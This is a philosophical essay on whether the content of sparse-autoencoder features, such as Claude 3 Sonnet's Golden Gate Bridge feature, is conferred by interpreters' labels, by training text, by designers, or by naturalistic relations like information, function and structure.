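According to the conferral view, people can give a feature content by labeling it, just as they can make one object stand for another. Suppose a retired officer explains a battle by letting a salt cellar stand for his regiment. Nothing about the salt cellar suits it to this role, but once he has said so, its place on the tablecloth represents the regiment's position. If he slides it forward at a point when the regiment fell back, he has told his guests something false. On this view, an interpreter should likewise be able to give content to a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations by calling it "Golden Gate Bridge".

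Many philosophers think people give words their meaning. According to an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sound is a word only if the intentions of a speaker, or perhaps of a community of speakers, give it meaning. Someone who thinks labels give features content in a similar way must also claim that a computer's states have no meaning except what people give them, and that people give features meaning by labelling them.

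### Symbols that mean nothing to the machine

The best-known argument for the first claim comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and English rules for matching some Chinese symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and by following the rules he passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word. Since he has everything that a computer gets from running the same program, he concludes that no program is enough for understanding. In his view, any aboutness that a computer seems to have belongs to the people who program it and use it.

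Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether a process can have properties that the person carrying it out lacks. His critics think it can, and Searle finds the idea absurd.

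Searle also explains why people are tempted to attribute knowledge to artifacts. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools extend our own purposes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work holds that words have derived intentionality, while the mind or brain has an intrinsic kind that is biologically more basic.

John Haugeland uses a cipher to illustrate the difference between symbols and their meanings. In his example, a machine prints the string "=5=1÷". This is gibberish in ordinary arithmetic, but the signs are only shapes, and a reader can assign them other meanings. If "=" stands for nine, "5" for division, "1" for equals and "÷" for eight, the string means 9 ÷ 9 = 8. If "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two, it means 1 + 1 = 2. The machine uses 15 signs, so there are over a trillion ways to shuffle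 their meanings, and nothing about the shapes makes one assignment more correct than another.

Haugeland doesn't treat the choice of scheme as arbitrary, because the second one turns all his sample strings into true equations. A reader who knows arithmetic can therefore predict how an unfinished string will end. Such interpretations are rare, and finding one is a discovery. He would not call a scheme an interpretation if it made the strings come out randomly false, because constant falsehood amounts to nonsense.

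Even if Searle is right, he has supported only the first of the conferral theorist's two claims. People might give a model's features their meaning without the labellers doing so. The meaning could come from the users, the programmers or the people who wrote the training text, or nobody may have given the features any meaning. Haugeland's cipher makes the second claim harder to defend, because it suggests that a reader can't make a string mean just anything by declaring that it does.

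### Does human thought have borrowed meaning too?

Dennett accepts that a computer's meaning is derived but holds that human meaning is too. His first example is the vending machine that moved to Panama. Dennett and Haugeland point out that its new owners could just as well use it as a doorstop. It detects one coin rather than another only because its designers, builders, owners and users share the intention that it should.

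According to Dennett, the meaning of the machine's response to its first Panamanian coin depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the owner of the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it would accept the local coin, it correctly identifies that coin from the start. If someone shipped it by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but that changes as soon as someone notices the machine is useful and puts it to work.

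His opponents, including Searle, accept all this about vending machines. They think people are different, because there is a fact about what a person's thought means, however anyone else interprets it. In reply, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century. She plans to be frozen in a capsule until 2401, and builds a robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. Since she can't direct the robot while frozen, it has to make its own plans, learn from its errors and negotiate with rival robots. On the traditional view, all of the robot's apparent beliefs still have only derived content, because it is her tool. But biologists describe human beings as machines that evolution built to preserve genes. If the robot's origin makes its content derived, ours is derived too, from natural selection.

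Dennett holds that real thoughts derive their meaning from genes, which have no thoughts. He grants that this sounds odd, but replies that natural selection can respond to reasons without representing them. For example, it favours hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic noise. He also accepts two consequences that many philosophers reject: that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, and that when two accounts of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right.

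Someone can accept most of this and still call the content of human thought original, because a belief that gets its content from evolution doesn't get it from an outside interpreter. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether a thought always has a single correct meaning.

Dennett's argument helps the conferral theorist because, if all content is derived, a feature's content is no less genuine for coming from somewhere else. But the argument doesn't support the claim that naming is the source of that content. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a detector of American quarters, or "two-bitser," with the words "Model A Two-Bitser" stamped on it. When the machine is put to use in Panama to detect a different coin, its job changes because of the new use, even though the stamp stays the same.

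### Renaming the bridge feature

Suppose researchers relabel the bridge feature "Sydney Harbour Bridge". No weight in the model or the SAE changes, so a model with the feature clamped still describes itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

This doesn't by itself refute the conferral view. The vending machine also works exactly as before in Panama, although its state comes to mean something else there. Two devices can be identical inside and differ in what their states are about, so a feature's content could change while all its effects stay the same.

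The test does show that a label can't fix any content that explains the model's behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. No computation in the model takes the label as an input.
2. So the model's activations and outputs, with or without steering, are the same under every label.
3. If the feature's content helps to explain those outputs, it must be a content that the feature has under every label.
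4. So the label doesn't fix that content.

The third step is questionable. Suppose that the model connects the bridge with San Francisco partly because the feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the new name made the feature about a bridge in Australia instead, the model would still say "San Francisco", but the feature's content would no longer help explain why. Also, Claude 3 Sonnet was answering questions in March 2024, and Templeton and colleagues didn't publish the label until May, so any content that helped produce the March answers must have been there before the label was published.

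A conferral theorist can reply that content doesn't have to explain the behavior of the thing that has it. When an officer uses a salt cellar to represent his regiment, it still pours salt as it did before. This reply is consistent, but it makes conferred content much less interesting to the researchers who write labels. They offer "Golden Gate Bridge" as part of an explanation of why the model produces certain words, and content that makes no difference to the model can't help explain its output.

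Renaming affects words very differently from features. If every newspaper and atlas began to use "Golden Gate Bridge" for the bridge in Sydney, travellers would book different flights, because readers know how other people use the name and act on that knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet had no part in labelling its Golden Gate Bridge feature. The label means the bridge in San Francisco because English speakers use the phrase for that bridge, and attaching it to a feature doesn't automatically give the feature that meaning.

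Labels can affect what a model writes if people build them into their tools. If a steering program lets users search for features by label and amplify the one they choose, then after the relabelling, a user who searches for "Sydney" would get a model that keeps writing about San Francisco. The label has changed which feature the user amplifies, but not the effect of amplifying it. The user would reasonably complain that the label was wrong. On the bolder version of the conferral view, on which naming is enough to give a feature content, she has no grounds to complain, because the feature has been about the Sydney bridge since the relabelling.

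### The feature as a gauge

The milder version of the conferral view, that people give a feature content by relying on it under a label, is much more plausible. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" states a truth even though it has no intentions, because it is doing what its makers designed it to do, which is to state the temperature.

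People could use a feature in the same way. Suppose that one travel company builds a monitor that flags customers' messages about the Golden Gate Bridge whenever the bridge feature rises above a certain strength. Another company uses the same feature and the same threshold to flag messages about famous landmarks. With invented readings, their results might look like this:

| Customer's message | Reading | Judged as a bridge monitor | Judged as a landmark monitor |
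|---|---|---|---|
| Walking across the Golden Gate Bridge | On | Correct | Correct |
| A boat trip to Alcatraz | On | False alarm | Correct |
| Tickets for the Eiffel Tower | Off | Correct | Miss |
| A refund for a cancelled flight | Off | Correct | Correct |

The same reading on the Alcatraz message is a mistake for one company and correct for the other. Each reading has content, and can be wrong, because of the purposes of the people who installed the monitor, so this is a clear case of derived intentionality. If a company switched from the first purpose to the second, the content of its readings would change even though the model stayed the same.

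There are limits on what people can achieve in this way. Dennett and Haugeland say that a device can take on any new purpose that the laws of physics allow it to serve reliably. If a company used the bridge feature to detect mentions of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the monitor would repeatedly flag text about San Francisco and be right mostly by accident. The company could call it a bad monitor for a while, but by Haugeland's standard, if the readings were wrong often enough, it would no longer make sense to treat them as being about Sydney at all. So whether a feature makes a good monitor depends on what it already does. The bridge feature makes a fairly good monitor for the Golden Gate Bridge because of a firing pattern that Templeton and colleagues found but did not create.

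Most features also have no users, and many of the labels that language models write will sit in a database that nobody relies on. Such features are like the vending machine that reached Panama by mistake. On the milder view, their labels give them no content until somebody uses the features.

Even when a monitor uses a feature, it's unclear whether the derived content belongs to the feature or only to the monitor. One reason to attribute it to the feature is an analogy with a fuel gauge, which has a float in the tank and a needle on the dashboard. If the needle's position is about the fuel, the float's position seems to be too. The monitor's reading depends on the feature's direction much as the needle's position depends on the float.

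But the float has no other use, while the model may already use the direction in its own processing. A birdwatcher treats a robin's song as a sign that a robin is nearby, and she is mistaken when the singer is a mockingbird. Rival robins take the same song as a warning to stay away. The birdwatcher really does use the song as a sign, but that doesn't tell us what the song does among robins. Similarly, the monitor's reading can mean "bridge" to a company whatever the direction does for the model. The SAE computes that reading outside the model.

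The conferral theorist's strongest case is when developers use the monitor to retrain the model. Suppose they penalise the model whenever the feature they call "Golden Gate Bridge" fires on text about Alcatraz, until it stops. The feature would then respond to a narrower range of text because people treated it as a detector for one bridge. If they had called it "San Francisco landmark", they would not have counted those firings as errors, and the model would have turned out differently. The label therefore helps to shape the content on which later behaviour depends. But it does so through the examples the developers penalise, so someone who found the feature after retraining would still have content to discover.

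### Meaning from the people who wrote the text

The text a language model learns from has meaning before anyone labels the model's features. When the engineers, tourists, journalists and novelists who produced that text wrote "Golden Gate Bridge", they meant a particular bridge. If the features get content from this source, it is derived content, but it does not come from the labeller.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, make a similar case for the words that models produce. They use externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker, to answer the worry that a model's words don't refer to anything because the model doesn't deal with the world as ordinary speakers do. Even if a model's inputs are only strings of text, the natural histories of those strings may be enough to connect the model's own words with the world.

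An example from the philosopher Saul Kripke shows why the history matters. A man's only belief about Einstein may be that he invented the atomic bomb, which is false. He still refers to Einstein when he uses the name, because he learned it through a chain of speakers that leads back to Einstein. If reference depended on having the right information, he could not refer to Einstein.

A history of this sort could also supply a connection to a real object, which steering can't. Clamping a Zeus feature and clamping a bridge feature may have much the same kind of effect, although only the bridge is real. But text about the bridge goes back to people who built it and drove across it, while text about Zeus goes back to storytellers and worshippers, not to a god.

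It is harder to say whether the feature shares this history. One reason to think it does is that it depends on the same text as the model's words do. If nobody had written about the bridge, training would probably not have produced a direction that responds to it. The feature also fires on sentences about the bridge in several languages, so it isn't tied to one English phrase, and the people who wrote those sentences were all writing about the same bridge. Features may even help the model use the right name. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas features with California features, the model named a different capital.

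However, Kripke's chain passes on a name. Each speaker hears it, repeats it and can be corrected by others who use it. Nobody gave the model a direction in its activation space, and nobody outside the model uses that direction as a word. The bridge feature also differs from the voltage in a telephone wire carrying the sentence "Paris is lovely". One could say that the voltage is about Paris because it encodes those particular words and equipment at the other end turns it back into them. The bridge feature doesn't encode any one phrase, and no fixed procedure turns it back into one.

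A connection with meaningful text can't give a feature content by itself. An SAE could find a bridge feature even in an untrained network, and the strings fed to that network have the same natural histories as those fed to a trained one. If those histories were sufficient, a network with random weights would have states that refer to the Golden Gate Bridge. A defender can avoid this result by requiring that the model learned from the text and therefore uses the feature. That seems reasonable, but then learning and use, rather than the authors' intentions, help determine the feature's content.

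The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that language models join the chain much as people do, because training leads them to use words as the people who wrote their training text used them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that a model processes a posting as data about which words follow which, not as a sentence with a subject that someone had in mind. On this view, training is less like conversation than like counting how often "and" occurs in Kant's books, which someone could do without caring what Kant meant. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of its training, which is weak evidence, since ChatGPT's output also included a statement that it was repeating published accounts.

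The comparison with counting understates what training can produce. A count of "and" can't be used to answer questions about Kant, and the critic grants that a model which predicts words well enough has implicitly internalised a semantics and a conception of the world. But the objection is stronger against a feature than against a word, because the feature never appears in the conversation. When a model outputs "Einstein", it at least produces the name the authors used, which readers can then use in their own conversations.

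### New names for new things

Bibliotechnism, a term from Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, is the idea that a language model merely passes on the meanings of the people who wrote its training text. It treats the model as a technology like a library or a photocopier, which gives people access to meaningful text without meaning anything itself. New sentences aren't an immediate problem for this view, because they can inherit their meaning from the familiar words in them. Lederman and Mahowald find a harder problem in novel reference, where a model uses a new name for a new thing.

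Suppose a hiker describes two unnamed hills behind her house and asks a model to name them. It calls the steeper one "Old Saddle" and later warns her that Old Saddle will be slippery after rain. The name seems to refer to that hill. No author of the training text used it for that hill, so the model can't have inherited the reference from them. One explanation is that the model, unlike a library, has intentions of its own. Another is that the hiker gives the name its reference by accepting it, much as the officer's guests accept the salt cellar as a stand-in. This explains how the two of them can go on using the name, but it is less convincing if the model uses the name in a calculation that she never reads.

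The example also shows why we can't conclude, just because a model's word refers to something, that a feature inside the model refers to the same thing. An SAE learns its dictionary before the hiker types anything, so it's very unlikely to contain a feature for her hill. The model probably keeps track of Old Saddle by combining directions for hills, steepness and the new name, and by attending to her description. If "Old Saddle" refers, it probably does so without a feature of its own.

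### Meaning from the people who designed the model

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which criticises Koch, also holds that ChatGPT's names refer. Unlike Koch, it attributes this to the intention of ChatGPT's designers, who set out to build a system that gives true and relevant answers and succeeded. The essay compares ChatGPT's use of names to automatic e-mails from a bank. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and each receives messages addressed to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind when the computer sends one, yet each message is definitely for one of them. The name gets its reference from the standing purposes of the bank and its customers, which go back to the forms the customers filled in.

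The designers' intentions don't take the place of what the authors wrote. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a language model, the copy would give the same answers. On this account, those answers would be neither true nor false, because nobody would have designed the copy and it would have no connection with anything people had written.

Features pose a difficulty because no designer chose them. The bank's programmers decided that "Samuel" should go in a particular place, whereas Anthropic's developers chose a training procedure that produced the bridge direction, among other results. Other researchers found that direction later with a separate network. If a feature's content had to match somebody's plan for that feature, the bridge feature would have no content.

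But parts often have jobs that no designer assigned to them. An engineer might ask a computer for the lightest bracket that can hold a shelf, and the computer might return a shape with a thin strut across one corner. The engineer never thought about the strut, but its job is to stop the bracket from bending, because that is how it serves the purpose she chose. If the developers of a language model want it to answer questions about San Francisco truthfully, and the bridge feature helps it do so, the feature may have a job that derives from their purpose in the same way.

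The developers' purpose doesn't determine what the feature's job is, however. The feature might serve their aim of getting true answers by indicating the Golden Gate Bridge, by indicating any San Francisco landmark, or by making the word "Gate" more likely after "Golden". Similarly, a thermostat designer's purpose covers the sensor, the display and the screws, but only the sensor and the display carry information about the temperature. We can tell the parts apart by finding out what each responds to and what it does for the rest of the device. Philosophers who explain content by the function a state acquired through evolution or learning try to do the same for internal states in general, without appealing to a designer.

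## Could a feature refer to the bridge without any interpreter?

A naturalistic theory of content explains in physical terms how one thing comes to be about another, by identifying a relation between a state and its object that holds whether or not anyone interprets the state. If the bridge feature stands in such a relation to the Golden Gate Bridge, it would refer to the bridge even if there were no interpreters.

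In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen point out that interpretability researchers face a problem that philosophers already had. Both groups try to work out what a physical system's states are about, and both started with correlations. Petersen holds that a satisfactory theory must let a state be wrong "by its own lights". A false sentence in Wikipedia is false because of what readers and writers take its words to mean, whereas a belief seems able to be false without anyone interpreting it.

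Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take five conditions from the main naturalistic theories. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. They argue that large language models meet all five, though they allow that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them to a degree. A theory of reference for the bridge feature must also explain why the feature is about the bridge and not about something that usually accompanies it.

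### Information and the disjunction problem

Smoke carries information about fire because there is seldom smoke without it. Informational theories hold that a state represents something partly by carrying information in this sense. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that a horse is present only if the probability of a horse, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. Others require only that the state raise that probability.

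The bridge feature easily meets the weaker condition, since nearly all its strongest firings are on text about the bridge and such text is rare. The feature is connected to the bridge through people who see it or hear about it and then write, but Goldstein and Levinstein think a long causal chain is no obstacle. They add that a barometer carries information about a storm even though neither causes the other.

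The feature carries information about too many things at once, a difficulty the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a cow in a dark field sets off the state that horses normally set off in you. We want to say you mistook the cow for a horse. But the state correlates best with "horse, or cow at night", and on that reading you made no mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlation alone can't solve this, because the cases we want to count as errors are part of the correlation.

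The bridge feature's weak firings raise the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fires on 200 passages, of which 120 are about the Golden Gate Bridge, 50 about other San Francisco landmarks and 30 about bridges in other cities, and that the 60 strongest firings are all on those 120.

| Candidate content | True of all 200 firings | True of the 60 strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 60% | 100% |
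| Bridge | 75% | 100% |
| San Francisco landmark | 85% | 100% |
| San Francisco landmark or bridge | 100% | 100% |

On Dretske's condition, the feature as a whole carries only the information in the last row, and so it has never misfired. If we count only strong firings, all four candidates meet the condition. A broader candidate always does at least as well as a narrower one that it includes, so this measure never gives us a reason to prefer the interpreters' label to a broader one that includes it.

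We could instead ask by what factor a firing raises the probability of each candidate. That factor equals the probability that the feature fires on passages of the candidate kind divided by the probability that it fires on passages in general. It is therefore highest for the kind of passage that most reliably makes the feature fire. If the feature fires on every travel-guide passage about the bridge but misses a few engineering reports about it, "Golden Gate Bridge in a travel guide" scores higher than "Golden Gate Bridge".

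Dretske's own remedy was to fix a state's content by the information it carries at the end of a learning period, so that later mistakes don't change that content. This doesn't help much here, because the model learned from text about every kind of bridge, and its response to other bridges was presumably in place when training ended.

Fodor separated errors from content by asking which connections depend on which. On his theory, a painted mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra without being part of its content, because mules would not trigger the concept if zebras didn't, while zebras would still trigger it if mules didn't. In the same way, the feature's response to other bridges would be an error if it existed only because the feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. That is plausible if the weak responses are guesses that the Golden Gate Bridge is present. If they come from interference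 between neighbouring directions, they depend on how the model packs its features together, and it is unclear how Fodor's condition applies. Researchers could retrain the model without any text about the Golden Gate Bridge and see what responds to the other bridges, but they would then have to decide which direction in the new model corresponds to the old feature.

### What training selected the feature to do

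Teleological theories use a thing's function to determine what counts as an error. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan applies the idea to content. If a brain state helped animals because it occurred when horses were present, its function is to indicate horses, and it malfunctions when a cow sets it off. Dretske's later theory also ties content to what a state has the function of indicating.

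Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the role for a language model that natural selection plays for organisms, since it keeps the weight settings that reduce prediction error. Mutations are random and training adjustments are not, but they see no reason why this should matter. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière build an account of reference on this idea in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. According to Rhee's summary of their account in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), an internal state refers to something outside the model if it has the right causal and informational relation to that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. On this account, the model doesn't need senses, but relations among words are not enough by themselves.

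To see what training selected the bridge direction to do, we can look at the correction that training applies. The loss in this case is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gave to the token y that actually came next. Rhee gives the rate at which the loss changes with the score of each token v: it is p_v for every token except y, and p_y − 1 for y. If we ignore the later layers, moving the activation slightly along a direction d changes the score of v in proportion to u_v · d, where u_v is the token's output vector. The loss then changes at the rate

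Σ_v p_v (u_v · d) − u_y · d

The first term is the direction's average push towards the tokens the model predicted. The second is its push towards the token that came next. Moving along d lowers the loss when the second term is larger.

Suppose a text has reached "the Golden Gate Bridge, in" and the model gives "California" and "Oregon" a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose also that d favours "California" by 2 and "Oregon" by 0, an average of 1. If the next word is "California", the loss changes at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1 as the activation moves along d, so training adjusts the weights to move the activation further along d on text like this. If the text is a novel that puts the bridge in Oregon, and the next word is "Oregon", the rate is 1 − 0 = +1 and training pushes the activation the other way. The calculation doesn't use the real bridge's location.

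Petersen concludes that a language model which writes "Santa exists" misrepresents the world only by our standard. By its own standard, it may be predicting tokens very well. But a part can serve one end by serving another, as a heart keeps an animal alive by pumping blood. Goldstein and Levinstein make this point in reply to critics who say that models merely predict words. A model might represent the world in order to predict what people write about it.

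Philosophers disagree about how to choose among such ends even for animals. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Nicholas Shea, who holds that the frog's task is to catch flies or food, because catching them is why the habit lasted. Karen Neander holds that the corresponding states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects. On Shea's approach, we should ask why the bridge direction reduced the model's errors, and part of the answer is that thousands of writers were describing the same bridge and so tended to agree. On Neander's, the direction indicates the property of the input that reliably sets it off, which is text of a certain kind.

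Williams thinks the answer depends on how developers trained the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed at predicting what people write but fail at naming the capital. Training on text selects only for predicting what people write. But developers often fine-tune a chatbot afterward on which answers people prefer, and people may prefer an answer because it is helpful or honest. The truth of an answer can then help cause the model's later behaviour. Claude models go through this kind of fine-tuning, so Claude 3 Sonnet may have a task that concerns the real bridge.

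One weakness of this argument is that raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also prefer "Warsaw". Their choices select for what they believe, which is closer to the truth than word statistics only to the extent that they check the facts. The first stage of training may also have already formed the bridge direction, and the second may have barely changed it.

Whatever its function, the feature can misfire without an interpreter. Suppose a text describes a red suspension bridge in Lisbon without naming it. The bridge feature fires strongly, later layers make "San Francisco" more likely, and the next word is "Lisbon". The model has made a bad prediction by the standard used in training. Accounting for such errors without an interpreter is an advantage over purely informational theories. But the firing is an error whether the feature's function was to indicate the Golden Gate Bridge or to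 indicate that "San Francisco" was likely to appear soon, so we can't tell from the error which function it had.

On this account, weak firings may not be errors. A passage about Alcatraz is more likely than most to mention the Golden Gate Bridge soon, so a slight push towards bridge-related words could improve the model's predictions. A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue would judge the case of a cow seen at night in the same way, by what the viewer expects. If you expect brown fur and black-and-white spots equally, "horse or cow at night" describes your state accurately, but if you confidently expect a horse and a flashlight reveals a cow, you were wrong. Researchers could test the feature by removing its weak firings and measuring whether the model's predictions get better or worse on each kind of passage.

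Other commenters raise objections that are more serious for features than for hearts. Selection acts on the network's output, not on each part separately. A network could recognise objects perfectly even if each detector responded to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, as long as the detectors together could tell everything apart. Training would then have given none of them the function of indicating horses. Later layers might also correct an early detector's mistakes, so the detector could misfire without causing the model to make an error.

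An apparent error may also come from the SAE. Training on text shaped the model's activations, while SAE training separately shaped the rule that determines when the bridge feature fires. SAE training selected for accurate reconstruction with few active features. By that standard, a feature that does not fire because a narrower one has absorbed its role is functioning well. A teleological theorist should therefore assign the function to the direction the model uses, not to the feature's firing.

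One commenter prefers to define functions by future selection, so that a response is an error if later selection will remove it. This definition works even for a cow at night that no ancestor ever met. But developers usually stop changing a model's weights, and if nobody trains it again, there will be no later selection and nothing it does will count as an error. Shea's answer to the case of a copy made by chance when lightning strikes has a similar limit. He holds that the copy has no settled content at first and acquires some as it learns from success and failure, but a copied language model with fixed weights would never learn.

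### Matching the structure of the world

On structural theories, content depends on a pattern of relations. A map represents a region partly because the distances between its marks preserve the distances between places. Rats have "place cells", each most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On such a theory, the bridge feature couldn't represent anything by itself, because its content would depend on how its direction relates to the directions for San Francisco, other bridges and so on.

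Language models contain many activation patterns whose relations to each other match relations in the world. Williams describes work in which the activations for colour words resembled each other in roughly the same pattern as the colours do. In another experiment, certain directions in activation space tracked the locations of places named in the prompt. But such matches are easy to find. The distances between points in a frog's neural activation space might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids. So Williams adds two requirements for representation. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system must succeed at its task because those relations match the ones in the world.

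Some evidence supports the first requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models that name the capital of a country. They took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the activations for other countries. This produced "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but its successes suggest that the model uses a general relation between countries and capitals.

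The second requirement is harder to test because the patterns in text can differ from the facts. Williams suspects, for example, that "Australia" occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could therefore adjust a model's activations to match either the political facts or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment helps more. Chen and colleagues ran roughly half of this test in 2023. They moved a model's activation for a city away from its correct coordinates, and the model became much worse at naming the country. Williams points out that they didn't test the word statistics. Chen's team also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

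Researchers could run a similar test on the bridge. Writers probably mention the Golden Gate Bridge more often with the Brooklyn Bridge than with the San Mateo bridge, which is much nearer. Bridge directions could be laid out by distance or by fame and shared mentions, and researchers could find out which layout later layers rely on.

Some researchers have hoped to answer this question by looking for agreement between models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, larger models arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways because they all approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren object that two models can arrange inputs alike even if nothing determines what either represents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models show more resemblances by chance. When the researchers corrected for this, many of the reported similarities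 disappeared.

### Use within the model

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns parts of these theories into testable criteria. A component of a model represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the component can misrepresent the property. Harding tests for information with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from activations alone. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers alter the component and check whether the model performs worse.

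The bridge feature meets the information criterion. It partly meets the use criterion, because clamping it changes the output, although this doesn't show that the model relies on it at ordinary strengths. Whether it can misrepresent depends on the task. If the task is to say which landmark a passage is about, then a firing on Alcatraz is an error. If the task is to predict the next token, it may not be. Williams notes that Harding is content to stipulate the task rather than look for one that is independent of human interpretation. This is reasonable for checking an engineer's claim about a model, but it relies on an interpreter to set the task, which a naturalistic theory can't do.

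Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) raise a further difficulty in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They hold that a state's content depends on its causes and effects within an algorithm that the system carries out, but there can be several ways to divide one system into states. For example, a device might take four digits, each 0 or 1, and check whether the answer to "do the first two match?" is the same as the answer to "do the last two match?" We could describe it as having one state for each pair and then comparing them, or as having one state for the first pair and another that already holds the final result. For the digits 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the final result is "different", so the last pair doesn't match. We can therefore translate each description into the other without loss, but only the first contains a state that stands for "the last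 two match".

An SAE dictionary is one way of dividing a model's activations into parts, and Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules about such divisions would allow too many claims about representation. A theorist who wants to define the bridge feature's content by its causal role must therefore first show that the feature is a legitimate part of the system.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They hold that a model conceptually understands something when it brings different appearances of that thing under a single representation. Their main example is the bridge feature. They consider the objection that any system that compresses text well will contain variables that correlate with things in the world, and reply that steering shows the feature to be "a causal lever that the system actively exploits".

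Steering shows that changing the feature's activation changes the model's output, but the researchers made that change. Beckmann and Queloz also suggest that Claude misapplied a concept when it called itself the bridge, but a false statement made while the feature was clamped is not an error by the feature. Their better argument that a feature can be in error follows Coelho Mollo and Millière and appeals to selection during training.

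### The bridge or mentions of it

Claude 3 Sonnet receives only text or the numbers that make up an image, so even a perfect bridge detector would respond only to text and pictures that people have made. The feature might therefore represent mentions of the bridge, counting pictures as mentions, rather than the bridge itself.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a well-known version of this point in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people at either end. They argue that it could answer messages about coconuts without being able to think about coconuts, since it has never had any way to connect the signals with the fruit. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus can represent, but they reply that a capable enough octopus might form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do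 about things too small to see.

Their main example, Othello-GPT, avoids this difficulty. It is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and changing the activations changed the moves it predicted. But a list of legal moves completely determines the state of the board. Sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge don't determine its colour in this way, because they can be false.

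The feature responds to several languages, so it doesn't represent the three English words of the name. Beckmann and Queloz report that it also fires on images and on descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF".

However, this variety is consistent with "mention of the bridge in any form". Beckmann and Queloz also describe a feature for eyes that fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in the typed face ":)", and on lines of code that draw eyes. These inputs all describe or depict eyes, though the colon is neither an eye nor a word for one.

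A librarian might put the same shelf mark on biographies of Napoleon in six languages and on a book of his portraits. The books get the mark only because of their connection with Napoleon, but the mark classifies books, so a librarian who puts it on a biography of Wellington has made a mistake about that book, not about Napoleon.

A defender of reference can reply that no horse enters a brain either. Light from a horse reaches the eye in many different patterns, and we say the resulting state is about the horse because the horse is what connects those patterns and what the perceiver has to deal with. On this reply, the shelf mark is different because the library uses it only to find books, never to work out anything about Napoleon. The bridge direction might resemble perception if later layers use it to infer facts about the bridge, such as its city or length, rather than facts about a text,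 such as its style.

Researchers could test this by replacing the bridge feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge in two prompts, one asking for the bridge's length and the other for the first letter of its name. If only the length changed, the feature would carry facts about the bridge and not about its name. But a sceptic could still say that the model had inferred only what texts report as the length. As in the Kraków case, a model that tracks the bridge and one that tracks reports of it give the same answers until the reports are wrong. The two models could behave identically, and the difference would then lie in the task they were trained on.

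Images help the defender in a way that extra languages don't, because a photograph depends on what stood in front of the camera rather than on what a writer believed about the bridge, as a Japanese sentence does. If the city painted the bridge green, new photographs would show green even if writers went on calling it orange. A model that learned from photographs would therefore have some contact with the bridge that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which makes it harder to say that the feature is about the statistics of words.

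However, the model's response to photographs doesn't show that photographs gave the direction its function. Training probably connected the images with the rest of the model's knowledge through captions, which are mentions. A photograph of a perfect replica would also activate the feature, so we face the disjunction problem again. Petersen gives a similar example of a brain cell that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to an impersonator. Firing on images as well as text is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to words. It is also some evidence that the feature is about the bridge, if we already accept a theory that favours the common source of varied inputs.

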